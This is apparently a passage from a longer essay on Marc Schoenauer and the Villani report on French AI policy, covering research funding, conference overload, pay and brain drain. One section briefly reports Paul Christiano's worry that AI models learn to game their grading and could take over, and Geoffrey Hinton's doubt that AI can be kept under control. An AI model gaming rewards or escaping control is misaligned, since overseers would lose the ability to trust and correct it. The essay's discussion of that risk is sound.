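The distinction between side effects and misuse applies to other parts of the report. A side effect can arise when everyone uses a measure as intended, while misuse means that someone exploits it. The plan to direct retraining at jobs under threat could lead to both. An official list of such jobs could have the side effect of putting young people off driving lorries long before self-driving lorries are ready, which would make the driver shortage worse. A company would be misusing the scheme if it held back its own training budget because the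 state would now pay.

Researchers who advise governments on AI usually know the technology much better than they know haulage or payroll. They should ask hauliers and drivers how they would respond to a measure, and say beforehand what result would count against it. Villani's team did part of this by proposing trials of retraining schemes before any general reform. Advisers should also review what became of their recommendations, as Schoenauer does briefly here.

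### Loss of control

Schoenauer has made no known public statement on whether AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. The 2022 slides don't mention either risk, and nobody asked him about them in the 2026 interview, so we can infer very little from his silence.

Villani and colleagues, in passing, called existential threats "speculative" and wrote of "the myth of Singularity". This fits what Villani later told parliament, that the whole team thought the danger lay elsewhere. They also observed that some of the most prominent figures in AI promoted such ideas. That may be a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the ideas are false. The team gave no argument that AI would remain under control, and moved on to the algorithms already in people's daily lives.

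The debate has since become much more urgent. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned of an AI takeover. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that AI may overtake human intelligence sooner than he once expected and that nobody yet knows how to keep it under control. The philosopher Daniel Andler doubts that strong AI is near. According to Florian Forestier, who interviewed him for the *Revue Politique et Parlementaire*, Andler thinks such alarms often hide more concrete dangers, including job losses and surveillance. But Andler set out his doubts in a book published in 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Christiano's argument also does not depend on whether Andler is right about how little AI resembles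 a human mind, because a system that is very good at getting high scores by the wrong means could be dangerous either way.

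## What has he said about AI hype and public research?

Near the end of their 2022 slides, Schoenauer and Lefèvre call the growth of AI research "exuberant and irrational", citing the more than 9,000 submissions received by NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The wording recalls "irrational exuberance", Alan Greenspan's phrase about share prices in 1996, when he headed the US Federal Reserve. Many internet companies later collapsed, but the internet worked. Schoenauer and Lefèvre likewise seem to be criticising the rush of research without claiming that the technology fails, because they say on the same slide that AI is or will be everywhere.

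### Too many papers

A rush can be irrational even when everyone in it behaves sensibly. Suppose a conference accepts a quarter of the papers it receives. A doctoral student who submits one paper has a 25% chance of getting it accepted. Submitting four equally good papers raises the chance of at least one acceptance to 68% (1 − 0.75⁴). Each student gains by writing more papers, but everyone then has more to review.

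The number of submissions alone doesn't prove that this does much harm. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers had two committees judge 882 papers independently, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them. The disagreement was slightly higher in a similar test in 2014, even though the conference received fewer than 1,700 papers that year.

NeurIPS submissions have kept growing, from 3,240 in 2017 to 21,575 in the main track alone in 2025. Researchers now also use AI to help write papers. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) sets out experimental rules for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its programme committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and an author must explain each one in a video. Authors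 and reviewers may both use AI. STOC had been receiving about 800 submissions, but its public list showed 1,665 in November 2026. Schoenauer and Lefèvre's complaint looks stronger now than it did in 2022, although they can hardly have had AI-assisted writing in mind then.

### Why freedom no longer keeps researchers

On the same slide, Schoenauer and Lefèvre write that technology giants now invest more in fundamental research, in both machines and people, than public bodies can. They call the companies' recruitment "pillages de cerveaux" (plundering of brains) and add that freedom of research is no longer the only criterion. Presumably they mean that this freedom used to make up for lower pay when researchers chose jobs.

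Villani's team had gone further in 2018 and questioned whether public researchers were still so free. The team said researchers in the best company laboratories had real freedom, though not equally everywhere, while public researchers spent more and more time applying for grants. Only about 12% of applications to the French national research agency succeeded in 2016 and 2017, and fewer than 5% in one European programme. At a 5% success rate, a researcher needs 20 applications on average to win one grant, which would take 40 weeks if each application took two.

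Schoenauer and Lefèvre answer that public research still covers every field. Another of their slides, on diversity, advises against putting all one's eggs in one basket and lists Inria's fields, from applied mathematics to computer networks. The slide gives no reasons, but Villani's team argued that big companies seemed to concentrate on the most visible topics, so public researchers might surprise them in neglected ones, such as knowledge representation or game theory, which could lead to the next revolution.

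If each of five neglected fields independently has a 10% chance of a breakthrough within ten years, a country that works on all five has a 41% chance of taking part in at least one, compared with 10% if it works on only one field. This assumes that each field would still have a 10% chance with a fifth of the money, which is false if the work needs a very large computer. Villani's team also warned against spreading money evenly over every topic.

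Schoenauer helped prepare PEPR-IA, the national research programme on AI, which planners began designing in late 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. According to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, generative AI did not emerge as a priority despite wide consultation of scientists. The programme instead chose frugal, embedded and trustworthy AI and mathematical foundations. Public researchers did work on language models. The BigScience project produced Bloom, which the auditors consider comparable to GPT-3, but nobody organised the companies and money needed to turn it into a product like ChatGPT.

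Schoenauer's own team lost people too. He told Inria Alumni in 2026 that Anne Auger and Niko Hansen, whose recruitment had helped the CMA-ES search method mature, left to work independently in 2016, and that Olivier Teytaud, Yann Ollivier and Isabelle Guyon left for "deep tech". Departures to companies only partly explain why the team's optimisation work dwindled. Auger and Hansen stayed in public research, and he says the team's topics had already scattered as it grew.

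### What Villani's team proposed

The team's main proposal for research was a network of four to six interdisciplinary AI institutes, known as 3IA. Each would bring AI specialists together with other scientists, students and companies, and its researchers would teach one or two courses a year. An international jury would choose the institutes, which would receive funding for at least seven years. To cut paperwork, researchers would buy equipment by card and have their work trips checked afterwards.

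The second concern was pay. A new researcher, after eight years of higher education, earned about 1.7 times the minimum wage, or roughly 2,550 euros a month before deductions. The team wanted to at least double starting salaries. *The Report in 10 Pages*, AI for Humanity's English summary, says that matching big technology companies' pay is unrealistic but calls doubling "a vital starting point".

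The team also wanted to let public researchers spend, for example, half their time in a company, which could top up their pay to the market rate. Lecturers would have to find someone to take over their teaching, but if the company paid for the replacement, the university should not be able to refuse. A law of May 2019 raised the limit on such work from 20% to 50% of a researcher's time.

Schoenauer later described this measure as "fraught with untenable constraints". He didn't say what they were, or whether he meant the proposal or the law, but some difficulties are easy to imagine. Suppose a lecturer on 3,000 euros a month keeps half of that and earns another 5,000 from a company. She now makes 6,500 euros, while the temporary researcher who teaches her classes has less time for the work that might earn him a permanent post. If she works on similar problems in both places, it is also hard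 to tell which employer owns an idea. Villani's team foresaw the ownership problem and wrote that even the best collaborations inevitably ran into it.

### What came of the proposals

The government announced 1.5 billion euros for AI over 2018–2022. The strategy's coordinator put the research share at about 700 million in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019). The auditors of the Cour des comptes later found that the state had committed 1.27 billion euros, including 588 million for research, but they warned that the ministries had great difficulty reconstructing the figures. The state had planned 128 million for higher education below doctoral level and committed none of it.

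The jury chose four institutes in April 2019, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse. The Toulouse institute gives September 2019 as its official start in *Bulletin No 113* (2021) of AfIA, the French association for AI, but the auditors say the institutes only really got going in 2021. Toulouse specialises in hybrid AI for uses such as transport, where a failure could be dangerous. It attracted from Lisbon Joao Marques-Silva, who works on logical explanations of what learned models do, and the CNRS then hired him.

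Together the four institutes have 150 chairs, which are funded research posts with money for a small team, but only 8% are international. Pailhès had told parliament that a French chair was worth between 250,000 and 1 million euros, while the biggest names could get 5 to 20 million in North America. The auditors conclude that France attracted fewer researchers from abroad than it had hoped, and report that some of those involved blame pay. A 2020 law set a floor of twice the minimum wage for new researchers. Going from 1.7 times the minimum wage to 2 is a rise of about 18%, whereas Villani's team had called for 100%.

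The auditors mainly criticize the state for relying on a series of competitions for temporary funding, which can fragment research. Villani's team had made the same complaint and then proposed a competition itself. It saw the contradiction and answered that its institutes would be large and last at least seven years, but the state funded them for four.

In November 2021 the government announced a second round, which became nine "IA Clusters", including the four existing institutes. It committed the first money three years later. By June 2025 it had paid out 61 of 360 million euros, after cutting the clusters' funding by 20% and their duration by two years. Most of the money pays for temporary posts. The auditors are still positive about the research effort overall. They credit it with preventing France from falling behind, and cite a ranking in which the country rose from fifth in 2021 to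 third in 2023 for research, training and infrastructure. They also estimate that about a third of the Villani report's recommendations remain largely undone.

The report could also be accused of favouring Inria. Villani's team wanted a national body to coordinate the institutes, and asked who could be better qualified than a research institute devoted to scientific excellence in the service of technology transfer and society. That sounds very much like Inria, and Schoenauer was the team's only member from there. The government gave Inria the coordination of AI research in 2019, and Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) shows that it still had the role. There is no evidence that Schoenauer wrote the passage. The competition didn't favour his own university, Paris-Saclay. The jury passed over its DATAIA institute, even though the report had said it already met almost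 all the criteria.

### Small teams in an age of large computers

When Inria Alumni asked which values he shares with Inria, Schoenauer put academic freedom first, calling it essential to science and especially to "blue sky" research, which has no application in view. His own career supports this. The CNRS left him alone while he installed computer networks and published little, and in twenty years there he never met one of its officials. A four-year contract might well have run out before he found his subject. His case may not be typical, though, because researchers who drifted for as long and found nothing are less likely to be interviewed.

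He also says that open science "should not even be up for debate". Scikit-learn, a free library of machine learning methods that an Inria team started, is a good example from the slides. It includes the popular methods except neural networks, so it also supports the case for pursuing more than one approach. The auditors call it the most widely used library of its kind in the world. But openness is more debatable than Schoenauer allows. Companies can use free software without paying for its upkeep, and the state is now spending 8 million euros on scikit-learn and related libraries, partly to earn something from them through a start-up. Villani's team had even considered letting European companies keep the intellectual property from joint projects, which is hard to reconcile with open science if they keep the results secret.

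Third, he values small teams that are more or less financially autonomous. He cites "small is beautiful" but admits that it "unfortunately seems outdated today".

Limited computing power is part of the reason. The state opened the Jean Zay supercomputer for AI research in 2019, much as Villani's team had recommended, and has since increased its power about eightfold. According to the Cour des comptes, researchers still request more than five times the computing time available. The latest extension added 1,456 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas Elon Musk's company xAI started its Colossus data centre in 2024 with about 100,000. A small public team cannot train a leading general-purpose model under those conditions, however much freedom it has.

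Small teams can still have important ideas. Three people in Toronto built the neural network that won the 2012 image recognition competition and trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Testing whether an idea works in the largest models now often takes far more computing. Small teams are better placed when the main difficulty is the data or the problem itself, as with the liver simulations described earlier.

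The pay gap has also widened at the top. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But "plundering" describes only part of what happens when researchers leave. Arthur Mensch, for example, left public research for Google DeepMind after a doctorate at Inria, but in 2023 he co-founded Mistral, France's best-known AI company.

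Freedom may also be regaining some of its appeal. Ifri (2026), a French institute for international relations, argues that American restrictions could make the United States less attractive to researchers in the long term and give France and Europe an unprecedented opportunity to recruit them, though it does not predict a mass exodus. France has been slow to prepare for such an influx. The state had planned 40 million euros for AI chairs tied to permanent posts but had committed none of it by mid-2025.

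Schoenauer advises young researchers at Inria to follow the main advances in AI without trying to cover the whole field. He encourages them to go deep into one or two topics and not to be afraid of a less explored direction, even one that looks crazy. For example, his team recruited Cyril Furtlehner in 2007, when the links between machine learning and statistical physics, which studies how large numbers of particles behave together, were far from obvious. In 2024 John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks that drew on statistical physics.

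He adds that people who take such a road should recognise that it may be the wrong one. That is sensible advice for someone with a permanent post, which he had from the start, but a researcher on a two-year contract can rarely risk pursuing a direction that may fail.
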